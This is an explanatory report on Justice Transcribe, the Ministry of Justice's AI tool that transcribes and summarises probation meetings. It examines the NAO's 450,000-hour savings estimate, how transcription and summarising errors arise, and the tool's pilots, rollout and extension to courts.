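# Justice Transcribe and the estimate of 450,000 probation hours saved a year

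## What the National Audit Office reported and what probation officers do

Justice Transcribe is an artificial intelligence (AI) tool that transcribes meetings between probation officers and the people they supervise in England and Wales, and drafts a summary for the written record. The Ministry of Justice (MoJ) developed it with HM Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS), the agency that runs prisons and probation. On 14 October 2026 the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits central government spending for Parliament, published a case study of the tool. The case study, *Productivity improvement*, is the first in a planned series on steps public bodies have taken to become more productive. Its headline figure is a possible saving of about 450,000 staff hours a year, as Scottish Legal News reported that day in *England: AI transcription tool saves probation officers time*.

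The October figure is a forecast of future savings. It almost certainly repeats an estimate that the Ministry of Justice published on 8 June in *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), since the two numbers match. The June estimate came from modelling by HMPPS, and the Ministry warned that it was "not a measure of observed time saved". It covered only the practitioners who supervise people through their sentences, a narrower group than "staff hours" suggests. The Ministry thought that wider uses might save more.

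By 29 July 2026, staff had used Justice Transcribe to summarise over 1.2 million meetings, according to the August edition of the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026). The Ministry counted those meetings from the software's usage logs, but it has no comparable count of hours saved.

### The institutions, and what kind of document this is

The NAO is independent of government and the civil service. Its head, Gareth Davies, is the Comptroller and Auditor General. His staff audit departments' accounts and write value-for-money reports, in which they examine an area of public spending, judge whether the taxpayer got value for it and recommend changes. Members of Parliament use this work to question officials. The Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) records a hearing on the Probation Service on 1 December 2025, which Davies attended and where the witnesses included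 Jo Farrar, the MoJ's top civil servant.

About five weeks before that hearing, the National Audit Office published a value-for-money report on the same subject, *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025), which illustrates what an audit involves. The auditors collected evidence from December 2024 to June 2025. They held around 30 interviews with officials and another ten with outside bodies such as the inspectorate and the unions. They attended more than ten board meetings of the programme that is reforming probation, visited local offices in London and Wigan, and reviewed more than 1,200 documents. They also examined the assumptions in HMPPS's staffing model. They concluded that performance had worsened since the government brought probation back under full public control in June 2021. However, they accepted HMPPS's data without checking it and did not validate the method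 it had used to time its staff's tasks.

The National Audit Office wrote the Justice Transcribe case study to offer learning and best practice to civil servants and public sector leaders who are considering their own productivity projects. It published the case study under "Insights" and keeps "Reports" for audits of accounts and reviews of value for money. The case study describes the decisions the MoJ and HMPPS took, how they governed the project, and how they tested, introduced and evaluated the tool. Both the audit and the case study have House of Commons paper numbers (HC 1354 and HC 615 respectively), so having a number does not mean that a document is an audit.

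This affects how far the 450,000-hour estimate can be relied on. Attributing it to the National Audit Office (NAO) is correct, but could suggest that auditors measured the time saved themselves. The NAO's other work is more cautious about such estimates. Its 2025 audit listed the transcription tool among the digital changes HMPPS was developing, called the estimated time savings from such changes uncertain at that stage, and recommended that HMPPS set up ways to validate nationally whether the changes were reducing workloads as estimated. In May 2026, the NAO published a guide to AI for public bodies. Digital Watch reported in *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies* that the guide warns against assuming productivity gains, because faster individual tasks do not automatically produce savings for an organisation, particularly where the work still depends on approvals or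 human judgement. This warning is relevant to probation, which depends on both.

The MoJ and HMPPS made the tool. The MoJ is the lead department for the justice system in England and Wales. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Justice 2025-26* (2026) reports that the department spent £17.2 billion in 2025-26, including £7.8 billion on prisons and probation. HMPPS is an executive agency that runs services on the MoJ's behalf, and the Probation Service is part of it. The Probation Service has 12 regions and 108 local units, and cost £1.45 billion to run in 2023-24. In March 2025 it had a caseload of 241,540 people, over two-thirds of them under supervision in the community.

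The organisations that developed Justice Transcribe also employ its users and produced the forecast of how many hours it will save. This is normal in government and no reason to think the forecast is wrong, but it means that nobody independent has yet checked it, as they would have for an audited figure.

### One appointment and the note that follows

The forecast concerns sentence management, in which a named practitioner supervises a person from the start of a community sentence, or from release from prison, until supervision ends. There are two main grades of practitioner. Probation Officers hold a professional qualification that takes up to 27 months to complete, and they handle medium- and high-risk cases. Probation Service Officers handle low- and medium-risk cases. In ordinary speech, and in most writing about Justice Transcribe, "probation officer" covers both grades.

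A man released from prison on licence two months ago, for example, is serving the rest of his sentence in the community under set conditions. His probation officer has already held an induction appointment, assessed his risks and needs, and drawn up a sentence plan with him. They now have a routine meeting, which for most people happens at least once a month. The officer asks about his progress on the plan's objectives and updates them. They discuss whatever is in the way, which could be drink or a job that fell through. It may well be housing, since 14% of people leaving prison in the year to March 2024 were homeless on release. The officer also needs to know whether he has kept to his licence conditions and attended his required programmes.

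Throughout this conversation, the officer is both helping the man rebuild his life and watching for signs that he may harm somebody. For *The Better Futures Project* (2026), the charity Nacro interviewed 74 people it had supported while they were under probation supervision. One theme was that rehabilitation suffers when public protection and risk management take over. Because the interviewees all had a charity's support, their views may not represent those of everyone on probation, but the tension they describe is part of the job. A remark about an ex-partner may call for both sympathy and a check with another agency, so the officer has to notice it, respond to it and remember it.

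Afterwards the officer writes the case note, the official record of the contact. The officer's duties largely determine what goes in it. The note needs to record whether the man attended and, if he did not, whether he had an acceptable reason. It also needs to cover his progress and problems, anything that changes the officer's view of the risk he poses, any warning the officer gave, and what they agreed to do next. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, a public tracker of the department's AI projects, describes timely and accurate record-keeping as essential to managing risk and supporting rehabilitation.

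The officer who wrote the note is the first to rely on it, a month later and after dozens of other conversations. If that officer falls ill or leaves, a colleague takes over the case and starts from the notes. Senior Probation Officers, who oversee practitioners' work, need the notes to follow what is happening in a case when they haven't attended the meetings.

A person on a community sentence who breaks its terms gets warnings and two chances to re-engage, and is then summoned to court, where the penalties include a new prison sentence. A person on licence gets three chances. If they keep failing to comply, for instance by missing appointments, the officer can trigger a recall, which may send them back to prison. Each of these decisions depends on a record of absences, excuses and warnings written at the time, so a case note about a missed appointment, or the reason given for it, can become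 part of the argument for imprisonment. If the person faces a fresh charge, the court may ask probation for a pre-sentence report on the causes of their offending and the risk they pose, and the earlier notes are an obvious starting point for its author.

HM Inspectorate of Probation judges the quality of work in individual cases. In 2024 its inspectors found that practitioners had adequately assessed the risk of harm in only 28% of cases, against 60% in 2018-19, though a change of method makes the comparison rough. HMPPS runs its own quality audits and employs managers to review cases in which a person under supervision commits a serious further offence. A reviewer who comes to a case months later can hardly reconstruct what the officer knew, and when, without decent notes.

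To write a note for all these readers, the officer has to recall a wandering conversation, pick out what matters for risk and for the plan, separate what the person on probation said from their own interpretation, and word it so that it would hold up if read in court. Typing during the meeting saves time later, but the officer has to look away from the person to do it. Writing the note afterwards means relying on memory, often while the next appointment is waiting.

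One officer who took part in the pilot of the tool described a day with ten appointments. The Ministry of Justice quotes the officer's account on its page about the pilot. "I walked out at 8pm with everything logged," the officer said, adding that this had never happened before and that the alternative was to spend the whole of the next morning catching up. The Ministry presumably chose the quotation because it flatters the tool, and one person's day proves little about the average. It does show how the backlog works, with notes from one day eating into the next. (It also shows an officer leaving the office at eight in the evening with the tool's help.)

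Case notes are only part of the paperwork. Staff told HMPPS that an initial risk assessment and sentence plan took them 7.2 hours on average, while HMPPS thought six should be enough. When HMPPS looked for work to cut, it asked staff about problems such as manual tasks and duplicate data entry. It acknowledged to the auditors that probation had tended to respond to each new risk by adding another process. Justice Transcribe helps with one part of this paperwork, writing up meetings.

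### What staff said, and the lessons the NAO drew

The case study's findings on the tool's effects come from staff who used it. They reported that they spent less time writing notes, kept better records and engaged more effectively with the people they supervise. All three effects are plausible. An officer who does not have to type or memorise can listen, and a draft made from a transcript is more likely to include details that a tired officer would forget.

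These are reports by staff, who are better placed to judge some things than others. Officers know whether they now go home with their notes finished. They are less reliable on how many minutes they save, because people are poor at timing their own routine tasks. They may also spend less time writing but no less time on the note overall, if they now have to read and correct a draft. An officer can say that a note is fuller and better organised, but checking whether it is more accurate requires comparing it with the recording. People on probation are at least as well placed as officers to say whether engagement improved.

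The Ministry of Justice's figures agree with the case study and have the same weakness. Between the tool's launch and 2 June 2026, users left over 63,000 ratings inside the application, averaging 4.7 out of 5. The Ministry notes that the ratings were voluntary and should not be taken to represent the views of all users. With that many ratings, a lot of officers almost certainly like the tool, but this is weak evidence for any particular number of hours saved.

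The NAO writes that introducing Justice Transcribe "makes more time available" for activities that directly contribute to public protection and rehabilitation. Staff accounts support the claim that it frees time, but the figure for how much time comes from the forecast.

The case study is most useful for its advice to other organisations, which includes involving frontline staff, testing a tool before deploying it widely, and using feedback so that the productivity benefits last. This advice is familiar, but organisations can be tempted to skip it. Davies called better productivity "essential if public services are to meet increasing demand with limited resources", and McClory Tiarks (2026), in a paper for HM Inspectorate of Probation, observes that AI's promise of lower costs and faster work is particularly appealing while the justice system is under such strain. HMPPS felt that pressure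 too, and the NAO's 2025 audit found that the pace of the wider reform programme left limited time for testing new digital tools and processes.

The NAO arranges the advice in five steps: identify opportunities for improvement, develop solutions that meet operational needs, implement change at scale, realise and sustain the benefits, and embed the improvements into everyday operations. HMPPS completed the third step when it gave the tool to all probation officers in early 2026. The estimate of 450,000 hours falls under the fourth, in which an organisation has to show that modelled time savings have actually occurred.

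## How a recorded meeting becomes a case note

Justice Transcribe drafts the case note, and the officer corrects it. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript of the words it recognises. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then summarises the transcript.

The Ministry of Justice has published little more than this outline. A government press release of June 2026, *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, adds that the tool records the conversation automatically. The steps between the recording and the case note are standard for this kind of software, though Justice Transcribe may differ in the details.

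### Making the recording

Before the meeting starts, the officer tells the person that software will record the conversation and explains what the recording is for. Data protection law governs much of what the officer has to say. The officer also has to judge whether recording suits the meeting. Someone who is about to disclose abuse, or who is convinced that the authorities are listening to him, may say less if he is recorded. If the officer decides against recording, he or she writes the note the old way, without a transcript.

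If they go ahead, a microphone converts the sound in the room into a series of numbers, typically 16,000 for each second of speech, which the device stores as an audio file. The officer decides where to put the device and when to start and stop it, and these decisions limit what later steps can use. The file will not include a remark made at the door after the officer stops recording, or anything visual, such as a nod, a shrug or a black eye. Echo, a television on during a home visit or a person mumbling will make the speech harder to recognise, and later steps can only partly correct for this.

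### Turning speech into text

The speech recogniser takes in the audio file and produces words, usually with the time at which each one occurred. It first cuts the audio into overlapping slices, each about a fortieth of a second long, and measures how much energy each slice contains at different pitches. A neural network, trained on many hours of speech paired with written text, then calculates which words are most likely to have produced that pattern. The calculation has two ingredients:

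P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

The probability of a particular sequence of words, given the recording, is proportional to how well those words fit the sound multiplied by how common the sequence is in the language. Older speech recognisers used a separate model for each of these two factors. Newer ones usually learn the probability directly, but common phrases still have an advantage because they occurred more often in the training material.

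The recogniser relies largely on the sound when speech is clear, and tends to choose the more common phrase when it isn't. This usually helps, because people mostly say common things, but it works badly for surnames, street names, drug slang and probation's many acronyms, which the recogniser is liable to replace with ordinary words that sound similar. Accents that were rare in the training data cause the same problem.

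Suppliers offer some remedies. Microsoft's speech service, for example, accepts "phrase hints" (lists of words to expect) and supports custom speech models. It also has a profanity filter, which an organisation like the Probation Service would want to consider carefully, since threats often include swearing and their exact words may matter.

Most speech recognition errors affect only a word or two and leave the surrounding sentences intact. Parker (2025), of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, notes in *Transcribing trust* that newer foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) have made speech recognition far more accurate and flexible. However, some recognisers of this newer type occasionally produce a whole fluent sentence during a silence or a burst of noise, so an invented statement can enter the transcript before any summarising begins.

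The officer has nothing to decide while the speech recogniser runs. *Reducing administrative burden for justice professionals with AI transcription*, a page on the government's AI Knowledge Hub, describes tools of this kind as transcribing in real time. An officer could therefore, in principle, spot a garbled name during the meeting, but only by watching a screen instead of the person they are meeting.

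### Counting the errors in a transcript

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate. To calculate it, a person listens to the recording and types out exactly what the speakers said. Software then lines up this reference text with the automatic transcript and finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other:

Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

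Suppose a man says "I did not miss the appointment on Tuesday", and the transcript reads "I did miss the appointment on a Thursday". The recogniser deleted "not", inserted "a" and substituted "Thursday" for "Tuesday". That is three errors for eight spoken words, a word error rate of 37.5%. Because insertions count as errors, a very bad transcript can score above 100%.

Outside suppliers produce Crown Court transcripts by hand, and Slator's *UK Confirms Trial of AI Transcription in Courts and Doctors Surgeries* reports that their contract requires 99.5% accuracy. If accuracy there means 100% minus the word error rate, the contract allows five errors in every 1,000 words. A half-hour supervision meeting might run to 4,000 words, so its transcript would contain 20 errors at the court standard and 200 at a word error rate of 5%. Most of those 200 would be harmless, such as a dropped "um" or "the".

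The formula gives every word the same weight, so losing "not" in the example counted as much as the stray "a", even though it reversed the man's meaning. The formula also doesn't account for who was speaking.

### Working out who spoke

A recording from a single microphone does not identify who is speaking. Software separates the speakers in a step called diarisation, which uses the audio and the recognised words to produce a transcript divided between "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2". The software converts each stretch of speech into a list of numbers that represents the sound of the voice, then groups the stretches with similar numbers. A person or another piece of software must then match the labels to the officer and the person on probation. If the tool leaves this to the officer, the decision is quick, but a mistake attributes everything each person said to the other.

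Smaller mistakes are more common. People talk over each other, and a "yeah" or a "no" is so short that it gives little evidence of who spoke. Two men of similar age and accent may end up under one label, and an interpreter or a partner who joins the meeting adds a third voice. Knowing who gave a one-word answer matters more in a probation meeting than in most business meetings, because the officer may read out an allegation and ask whether it is true. A wrong label could then make the officer's own "right" look like an admission by the person on probation.

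### Drafting the summary

The language model receives the labelled transcript and written instructions, which typically set the length and tone and may include a template with headings such as attendance, risk and agreed actions. It then drafts the note. The officer does little at this stage, perhaps choosing a template if the tool offers several.

The model produces the draft one fragment of a word at a time. For each position, it calculates a probability for every fragment it could add, given the instructions, the transcript and the draft so far, and the software picks one of the likelier candidates. Then it repeats the calculation with that fragment included. Written out, the probability of a whole draft is the product of all these steps:

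P(draft) = P(fragment 1 | instructions, transcript) × P(fragment 2 | instructions, transcript, fragment 1) × ...

The transcript strongly influences every step, so most sentences in a good summary are true to it. But the procedure does not require any sentence to correspond to a particular line of the transcript. A sentence that appears in thousands of similar documents can have a high probability even if nobody in the meeting said anything like it. A statement with no basis in what was said is called a hallucination. A template can make hallucinations more likely, because the model may write something under a heading even when the meeting did not cover that topic.

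Summaries can omit important details because they have to leave out most of the conversation, and the model has no direct knowledge of what matters in this case. A passing remark about an ex-partner's new address could be the most important thing in the meeting, yet take up only one line of a transcript that includes twenty minutes on a housing application. Good instructions help, but whoever writes them cannot foresee every such remark. Summaries can also lose doubt and change tense, so that "I might go to the group" becomes "he will attend the group".

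This is why the two technologies fail differently. A recogniser follows the sound from moment to moment, and its mistakes are often visible, such as a word that makes no sense in context. A language model's summary is fluent even when it is wrong, and the model can also hide the recogniser's mistakes. If a man complains that his ankle tag is rubbing and the recogniser writes "bag", the model may well correct the word using the surrounding words. But the same process can turn a garbled sentence into a clear one that the man never said.

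### An invented example

The following exchange is invented. Ryan is on licence, and one of his conditions forbids him to visit his ex-partner, Kelly. "I can't go round to Kelly's," he tells his officer. "She messaged me Saturday and I didn't reply." The officer asks, "Why did you miss the alcohol session on Tuesday?" Ryan answers, "I was up the hospital with my mum. I've got the letter." Then he says, "I've got to be out of my brother's by Friday," and the officer replies, "I'll ring the housing team this afternoon."

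The transcript of this exchange contains two mistakes. It has "can" in place of "can't", an easy error because English speakers often barely sound the final "t". It also puts the officer's offer to ring the housing team under Ryan's name, straight after his sentence about his brother's home. From this transcript, the language model drafts the following summary:

> Ryan said he is able to visit Kelly. She messaged him on Saturday and he did not reply. He missed Tuesday's alcohol session. He has to leave his brother's home by Friday and will ring the housing team this afternoon. The officer reminded him of his licence conditions.

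It reads like a competent note, and it contains four errors.

| Error | What went wrong | How it looks to the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Misheard word | Ryan said "can't" and the transcript has "can" | A clear statement that happens to contradict his licence, which may make the officer stop |
| Wrong speaker | The officer offered to ring the housing team | A sensible task for Ryan, unless the officer remembers making the offer |
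| Omission | The hospital visit and the letter are missing | Nothing looks wrong, since he did miss the session |
| Hallucination | Nobody mentioned the licence conditions in general | A routine sentence of the kind that ends many notes |

Each error could cause harm later. A colleague who takes over the case might believe Ryan is visiting Kelly. Nobody rings the housing team, and at the next meeting Ryan appears not to have done something he had agreed to. His absence goes on file without the acceptable reason he gave. If he later faces recall, the note is evidence of a reminder he never received.

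The transcript would still have scored well on word error rate. The speakers said 52 words and the recogniser got one wrong, so the rate is 1.9%. It doesn't count the wrong speaker label or any errors in the summary.

An officer who compares the summary with the transcript would find the missing hospital visit and the invented reminder. The other two errors are in the transcript itself and the summary repeats them, so the officer would need the recording or a good memory of the meeting to catch them.

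### Review, correction and filing

The officer now has the draft, probably the transcript, and a fresh memory of the conversation if the review happens soon. They decide what to keep, correct and delete, until they have a note they are prepared to vouch for. In a July 2026 written answer about AI legal assistants, the Ministry of Justice said that the use of its AI tools is subject to "clear human oversight", with a suitably qualified person reviewing the outputs (UK Parliament, 2026). In the courts pilot, practitioners use the tool to prepare pre-sentence reports, and the Ministry expects them to "review and refine" the draft notes, which are only one of several inputs to the finished report.

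Reviewing a draft note means more than proofreading it. Recidiviz's *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* describes how the organisation's trained evaluators test AI tools for officers and case managers by comparing the outputs with defined criteria. They find subtle distortions, missing context and text that is technically accurate but misleading in practice. "He missed Tuesday's alcohol session" is an error of the last kind. A probation officer has a great advantage over these evaluators because the officer was at the meeting. But the officer is also much busier, and reading a plausible draft can change how they remember the meeting, which makes errors harder to spot. An officer who jots down the main points before opening the draft is better placed to notice what it lacks.

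The officer also has to add what the microphone could not pick up. Ryan may have smelled of drink or seemed frightened when he mentioned Kelly. The note should also include the officer's own view of the risk, which will be in the transcript only if the officer said it aloud in front of Ryan.

Finally, the approved note goes into nDelius, the Probation Service's case management system, as a dated entry in the person's record. The officer must check that it is the right record, mark whether the person attended, and decide whether anything in the note requires further action, such as a new risk assessment or a call to the police.

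How the text gets from Justice Transcribe into nDelius is unclear. The June press release mentions only the old process, in which officers manually transferred handwritten notes into digital systems. *Prisons and probation*, a page of the government's roadmap for digital services, lists Justice Transcribe and Manage People on Probation as separate services that both launched nationally in April 2026, which leaves open whether they exchange data. Copying and pasting takes time, and an officer can put a note in the wrong file. An automatic transfer avoids both problems, but without a firm approval step, unread drafts will become official records.

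### The models, cloud services and templates

The Ministry of Justice does not name the speech recogniser, the language model or the cloud service behind Justice Transcribe in its Action Plan Explorer or on *Speech AI*, its page about the pilot. The June press release does not name them either, and none of the three sources reproduces the template or the instructions for the summary. Much of this information belongs in a record under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), the government's format for publishing how a public body uses an algorithmic tool. The Ministry still listed that record as in progress in a version of the Explorer with usage figures up to 14 September 2026, by which time the tool had been in use for more than 11 months.

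Minute, a public-sector transcription tool from i.AI, the government's in-house AI team, may work differently from Justice Transcribe. Parker lists the two as separate tools, and the official descriptions of Justice Transcribe don't indicate that one is built on the other. According to Minute's public code page, the application can use Azure Speech-to-Text and AWS Transcribe, the speech services of Microsoft and Amazon, and selects a service based on the length and quality of the audio.

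Without these details, an outsider cannot assume that error rates measured on another product apply to Justice Transcribe. Even the Ministry's own test results would apply only to the versions it tested, because a new model or a reworded instruction can change which errors appear. An organisation buying a similar tool should therefore ask the supplier for each model's name and version, the full text of the template and instructions, and notice before any of them changes.

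## Piloting the tool, giving it to all officers and extending it to courts

The work behind Justice Transcribe goes back to at least February 2025. Shabana Mahmood, then Justice Secretary, promised 1,300 new probation officers by March 2026 and technology to give officers more face-to-face time with offenders in a speech at a London probation office on 12 February, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Probation Service to cut crime by focusing on dangerous offenders*. The plans included a digital tool to bring together each person's information and a trial of a new system for assessing risk. The government also said it would explore using AI to record and transcribe supervision meetings. About 13 months later, every probation officer in England and Wales had Justice Transcribe.

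### Why note-taking, and why in-house

Officers write up every meeting, so even a small saving on each note adds up. ZenML's *Forward-Deployed AI Engineering in UK Government Justice System* (2026), a software company's summary of a talk by the Ministry's AI team, describes transcription as "low-hanging fruit" for government. Speech recognition was already mature, and officers can check a draft minutes after the meeting ends. They can't check a risk score so soon, because it may take years to find out whether the person reoffends.

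Starting with transcription, the easiest task, leaves the harder ones for later. In *Announcing the first UK government Forward Deployed Engineers*, Dan James and Sam Lhuillier, who lead the team, describe a probation officer who "juggles 15 systems to write one report". Transcription speeds up some of that officer's writing but doesn't reduce the number of systems.

The Ministry set up the Justice AI Unit in late 2024, and Justice Transcribe is one of the unit's projects. James (2025), who directs the unit, writes in *Welcome to the Justice AI Unit blog* that it prefers small teams working alongside frontline staff, and that "even a team of two can build and scale the right thing". ZenML reports that two engineers did most of the work on a probation product that went from a first version to every probation office within a few months. ZenML doesn't name the product, but the description fits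 Justice Transcribe.

"In-house" probably refers to the application and not to the AI models inside it. Training a large language model is far beyond a team of two, and James writes that the unit had partnered with leading companies to get secure access to such models. Building the application gave the Ministry control over what officers see and how quickly that changes. The Ministry can also adapt the software for courts without negotiating a new contract. But it has to maintain and secure the product itself, and it depends on a few engineers who could leave. A commercial supplier would take on the maintenance and bring experience from other customers, though it would normally charge for each user or each hour of audio.

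Neither the Ministry's press releases of July 2025 and June 2026 nor James's posts compare the cost of building with the cost of buying, so another organisation cannot take the Ministry's choice as evidence that building is cheaper. That organisation could also adapt Minute, i.AI's transcription tool, whose code is public.

### The 2025 pilots and their two results

The Ministry of Justice was piloting transcription in probation by June 2025. It ran the pilots in two of the 12 probation regions, Wales and the combined region of Kent, Surrey and Sussex. The ministry does not say on its pilot page why it chose these regions, how many officers took part or whether they volunteered.

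The page reports a 75% reduction in note-taking time and a staff rating of 4.5 out of 5. The Ministry of Justice's *AI in Action*, on the same website, puts the reduction at 50%. The Ministry used the lower figure again on 31 July 2025 in *AI to stop prison violence before it happens*, the press release launching its AI strategy. Civil Service World's *'AI for all': MoJ launches AI action plan for civil servants* also gives 50%, but it attributes the figure to the department, so it is not independent confirmation.

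A 75% reduction in note-writing time would save one and a half times as many hours in total as a 50% reduction. For a note that takes 20 minutes to write by hand, the saving would be 15 minutes rather than ten.

The published material does not show whether the two figures come from different pilots, tools or ways of measuring. The Ministry wrote of piloting "tools", in the plural, so the two regions may have tried different products. On the AI Knowledge Hub, the Ministry of Justice attributes the 75% to "early pilot testing", and the 50% may come from a later, larger group that included fewer enthusiasts. One figure may also cover only the writing, while the other includes the time spent checking the draft. The Ministry does not give a starting point in minutes, a sample size or a timing method for either figure.

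It is also uncertain whether either figure describes Justice Transcribe. In the July press release, the Ministry said that "the tool" from the pilots would go to all probation officers, which suggests it was the same one. But the Ministry's usage data for Justice Transcribe begin on 7 October 2025, nearly ten weeks after that release, and press coverage in October called it a new in-house tool. The pilot officers may have used an earlier version or different software.

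The rating has similar problems. The pilot page presents 4.5 out of 5 as a score for "usability and effectiveness", while the AI Knowledge Hub page describes it as a staff satisfaction score. These are different measures, since officers could be satisfied with an awkward tool if it saved them typing. Without the number of respondents, readers also can't tell whether the rating came from a dozen keen volunteers or from every officer in Wales.

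The remaining evidence consists of comments. The Justice AI Unit's *Building a faster, fairer, and more accessible system with AI* quotes seven members of probation staff, all enthusiastic. One Probation Services Officer welcomed having time to "look at the person in front of me", which is specific and believable. The page also quotes David Lammy, the Deputy Prime Minister, saying that trials of Justice Transcribe had saved 25,000 hours. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe report* (2026) shows that this figure is a count of meetings multiplied by an assumed saving per meeting, rather than the result of timing anyone in a trial. The Ministry labels it as illustrative.

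The pilots give some reason to think that officers spent less time writing notes, because both figures indicate a reduction and the staff comments are consistent with that. The pilots don't provide a reliable percentage that another organisation could use in its own business case.

### From 1,000 officers to all of them

On 20 October 2025, the junior minister Jake Richards told Parliament that the pilots were still running and that early feedback and evaluations had been positive. He said the findings would "inform future decisions on wider deployment", in a written answer republished on Parallel Parliament's *Probation* page (2025). Yet the Ministry had already promised in July to give the tool to all probation officers.

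Within days of Richards's answer, Lammy, who had succeeded Mahmood as Lord Chancellor, announced that 1,000 probation officers would get Justice Transcribe (Jacqueline So, *UK justice ministry to implement AI-powered transcription tool for offender conversations*, 2025). He was speaking at a conference held by OpenAI, and *Ministry of Justice partners with OpenAI to boost AI usage* (2025) adds that 2,500 of the Ministry's employees were to get OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise at the same time. The Ministry's partnership with OpenAI does not show that Justice Transcribe runs on OpenAI's models.

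The Justice AI Unit summarises its strategy as "Scan, Pilot, Scale", with pilots in the first year and a second year in which it will "scale what works". Scaling only what works requires that a pilot be able to stop a project. Ministers announced the national rollout of Justice Transcribe at least 11 weeks before its pilots finished, so the findings could still improve or delay the tool, but abandoning it would have been embarrassing.

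Expanding to 1,000 officers first was still sensible. A fault that affects 1,000 people is easier to fix than one that affects 12,000, and users had summarised over 150,000 meetings by 12 February 2026, a far more demanding test than a small pilot. The staged expansion also left most officers without the tool for several months, which gave the Ministry a natural comparison group, provided somebody was recording how long both groups spent on their notes.

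Scottish Legal News reported that the National Audit Office dates the full rollout to February and March 2026. The government's digital roadmap, *Prisons and probation*, puts the national launch in April. Officers most likely received access in February and March, before the formal launch, though neither source mentions the other's date. By September the tool had reached over 12,000 officers, according to the Ministry of Justice.

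Manage People on Probation, a new sentence plan and an online check-in service also launched nationally in the same month, according to the roadmap. The roadmap credits all four services together with "early evidence of reduced administrative workload", so it is hard to tell how much any one of them contributed. If officers spent less time on administration in May 2026 than in January, Justice Transcribe could be responsible for most of the change or very little of it. The time spent learning four new services at once could also have hidden some of the benefit for a while.

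The roadmap also mentions "no reported incidents", without defining an incident. This is reassuring about events that people notice, such as a long outage or a known data breach, but much less informative about errors in the notes. Officers who spot an invented sentence will probably just delete it without reporting it, and they can't report one they miss.

### Governance, training and cost

James Timpson signed the foreword to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan for Justice* (2025) as both minister for prisons and probation and the department's lead minister for AI. Having one minister responsible for both the service and its new technology probably made decisions quicker, but it also meant that no second minister had a reason to question whether the tool was ready.

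James writes that specialists in policy, risk and security sit with the engineers and designers in the Justice AI Unit. ZenML adds that the unit involves unions, ethics committees and policy teams from the start of a project. The unit prefers to show governance committees a working prototype, with evidence of how staff used it, instead of a written proposal. Committees can judge software better when they see it in use, but by then the engineers have put work into it and some officers depend on it, which makes it harder to refuse. ZenML also reports that the unit's platform engineers are there to "bat away any questions or concerns" from headquarters about security and data. This may have been a joke, and the same summary describes strong security foundations, but an organisation copying the model should make sure someone outside the team can insist on answers to such questions.

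Continuous development also complicates approval. "We move continuously, not in phases," James writes, and the unit often releases a new function to selected users before deciding whether to keep it. This gets faults fixed quickly, but the software a committee approved one month may behave differently the next, so the approval needs to state which changes require a fresh decision.

The unit's strongest claim is that it involves frontline staff. According to ZenML, the unit's engineers spend two or three days a week in prisons, probation offices and courts, where they watch how people work instead of relying on official procedures, which often differ from practice. Probation officers message the engineers directly to report faults or ask for features. After the October expansion, James and Lhuillier announced the first three "forward deployed engineers", whose job is to work this way. James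 had written in June that the unit already placed technologists in frontline roles, so the practice seems to be older than the job title.

An officer who finds that the template has no place for a missed appointment can therefore tell somebody able to change it. However, the unit has only about 40 people, who also serve prisons and courts, and the Probation Service has 108 local units. Officers who send messages are likely to be the ones who use the tool most, so the engineers would need to seek out those who tried it twice and gave up.

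Less information is available about training. ZenML describes short videos, calls and on-site demonstrations that avoid technical terms, so engineers say a feature will "work offline" instead of explaining how the software stores data. The roadmap, the Action Plan Explorer and the Ministry's June 2026 press release on the rollout do not mention a course. One hour of training for each of 12,000 officers would take 12,000 hours, under 3% of the 450,000 hours that the Ministry expects to save in a year. That hour would be well spent on how to find errors in a convincing draft, since most people can learn to start a recording in a few minutes.

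The published figures are too broad to show what Justice Transcribe cost to build or costs to run. The July 2025 press release mentions an £8 million pledge for technology to assess risk and reduce administration in probation, of which transcription is only a part. It also mentions an increase of up to £700 million, or almost 45%, in the Probation Service's funding, which covers much besides software. The running cost matters more than it would for ordinary software, because suppliers of speech recognition and language models usually charge by the amount of audio or text they process, so each additional meeting adds to the bill. Without a total, nobody outside the Ministry can calculate the cost of an hour saved.

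### Pre-sentence reports

In the courts pilot, Justice Transcribe drafts notes of probation practitioners' interviews with defendants for pre-sentence reports. According to the Action Plan Explorer, the pilot will assess whether the tool improves efficiency, makes reports more consistent and contributes to better-informed sentencing. The Explorer does not give the number of courts, the length of the pilot or any results.

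Writing up an interview for a pre-sentence report is similar to writing up a supervision meeting, but there is less time to catch an error. Someone who meets his probation officer every month can correct a misunderstanding at the next appointment, while a defendant may speak to the report's author only once and be sentenced soon afterwards. If he says he stopped drinking before the offence and the draft note records that he stopped after it, the practitioner could carry the mistake into an otherwise careful analysis of why he offended. His lawyer may notice, if the lawyer reads the report closely and has time to ask him about it.

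Efficiency will be the easiest of the pilot's aims to measure. Testing whether reports lead to better sentencing is much harder, because there is no agreed correct sentence for each case. The Ministry could at least compare how many factual corrections defendants and their lawyers request in reports prepared with and without the tool.

### Judges in the asylum tribunal

The Immigration and Asylum Chamber hears appeals against Home Office decisions, including refusals of asylum. HM Courts and Tribunals Service, the agency that runs the courts, piloted AI transcription there in 2025. The government called the early findings "encouraging", according to the Law Society Gazette. The Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts* reports less administrative work and faster preparation of decisions, but gives no numbers.

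On 9 June 2026, the Ministry said that the tribunal was trialling "a similar tool" to Justice Transcribe. The roadmap records a rollout of Justice Transcribe itself to the tribunal in the same month, while the Explorer now lists a tool called Judicial Transcribe as in use across the whole Chamber. The two names may refer to the same software or to two versions of it, and the Ministry doesn't explain which. The results from probation therefore can't be assumed to apply to the tribunal.

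The sources also differ on what judges use the tool for. According to the roadmap, it allows judges to transcribe their judgments, while the Explorer describes a wider use that includes evidence and arguments. A judge dictating a decision is the only speaker, knows what they meant to say and can correct the text straight away. Evidence in an asylum appeal is much harder to transcribe. The appellant may be describing torture in a second language or through an interpreter, and the case may depend on whether the account is consistent. If the software gets a date wrong, a truthful witness could appear to have changed their story.

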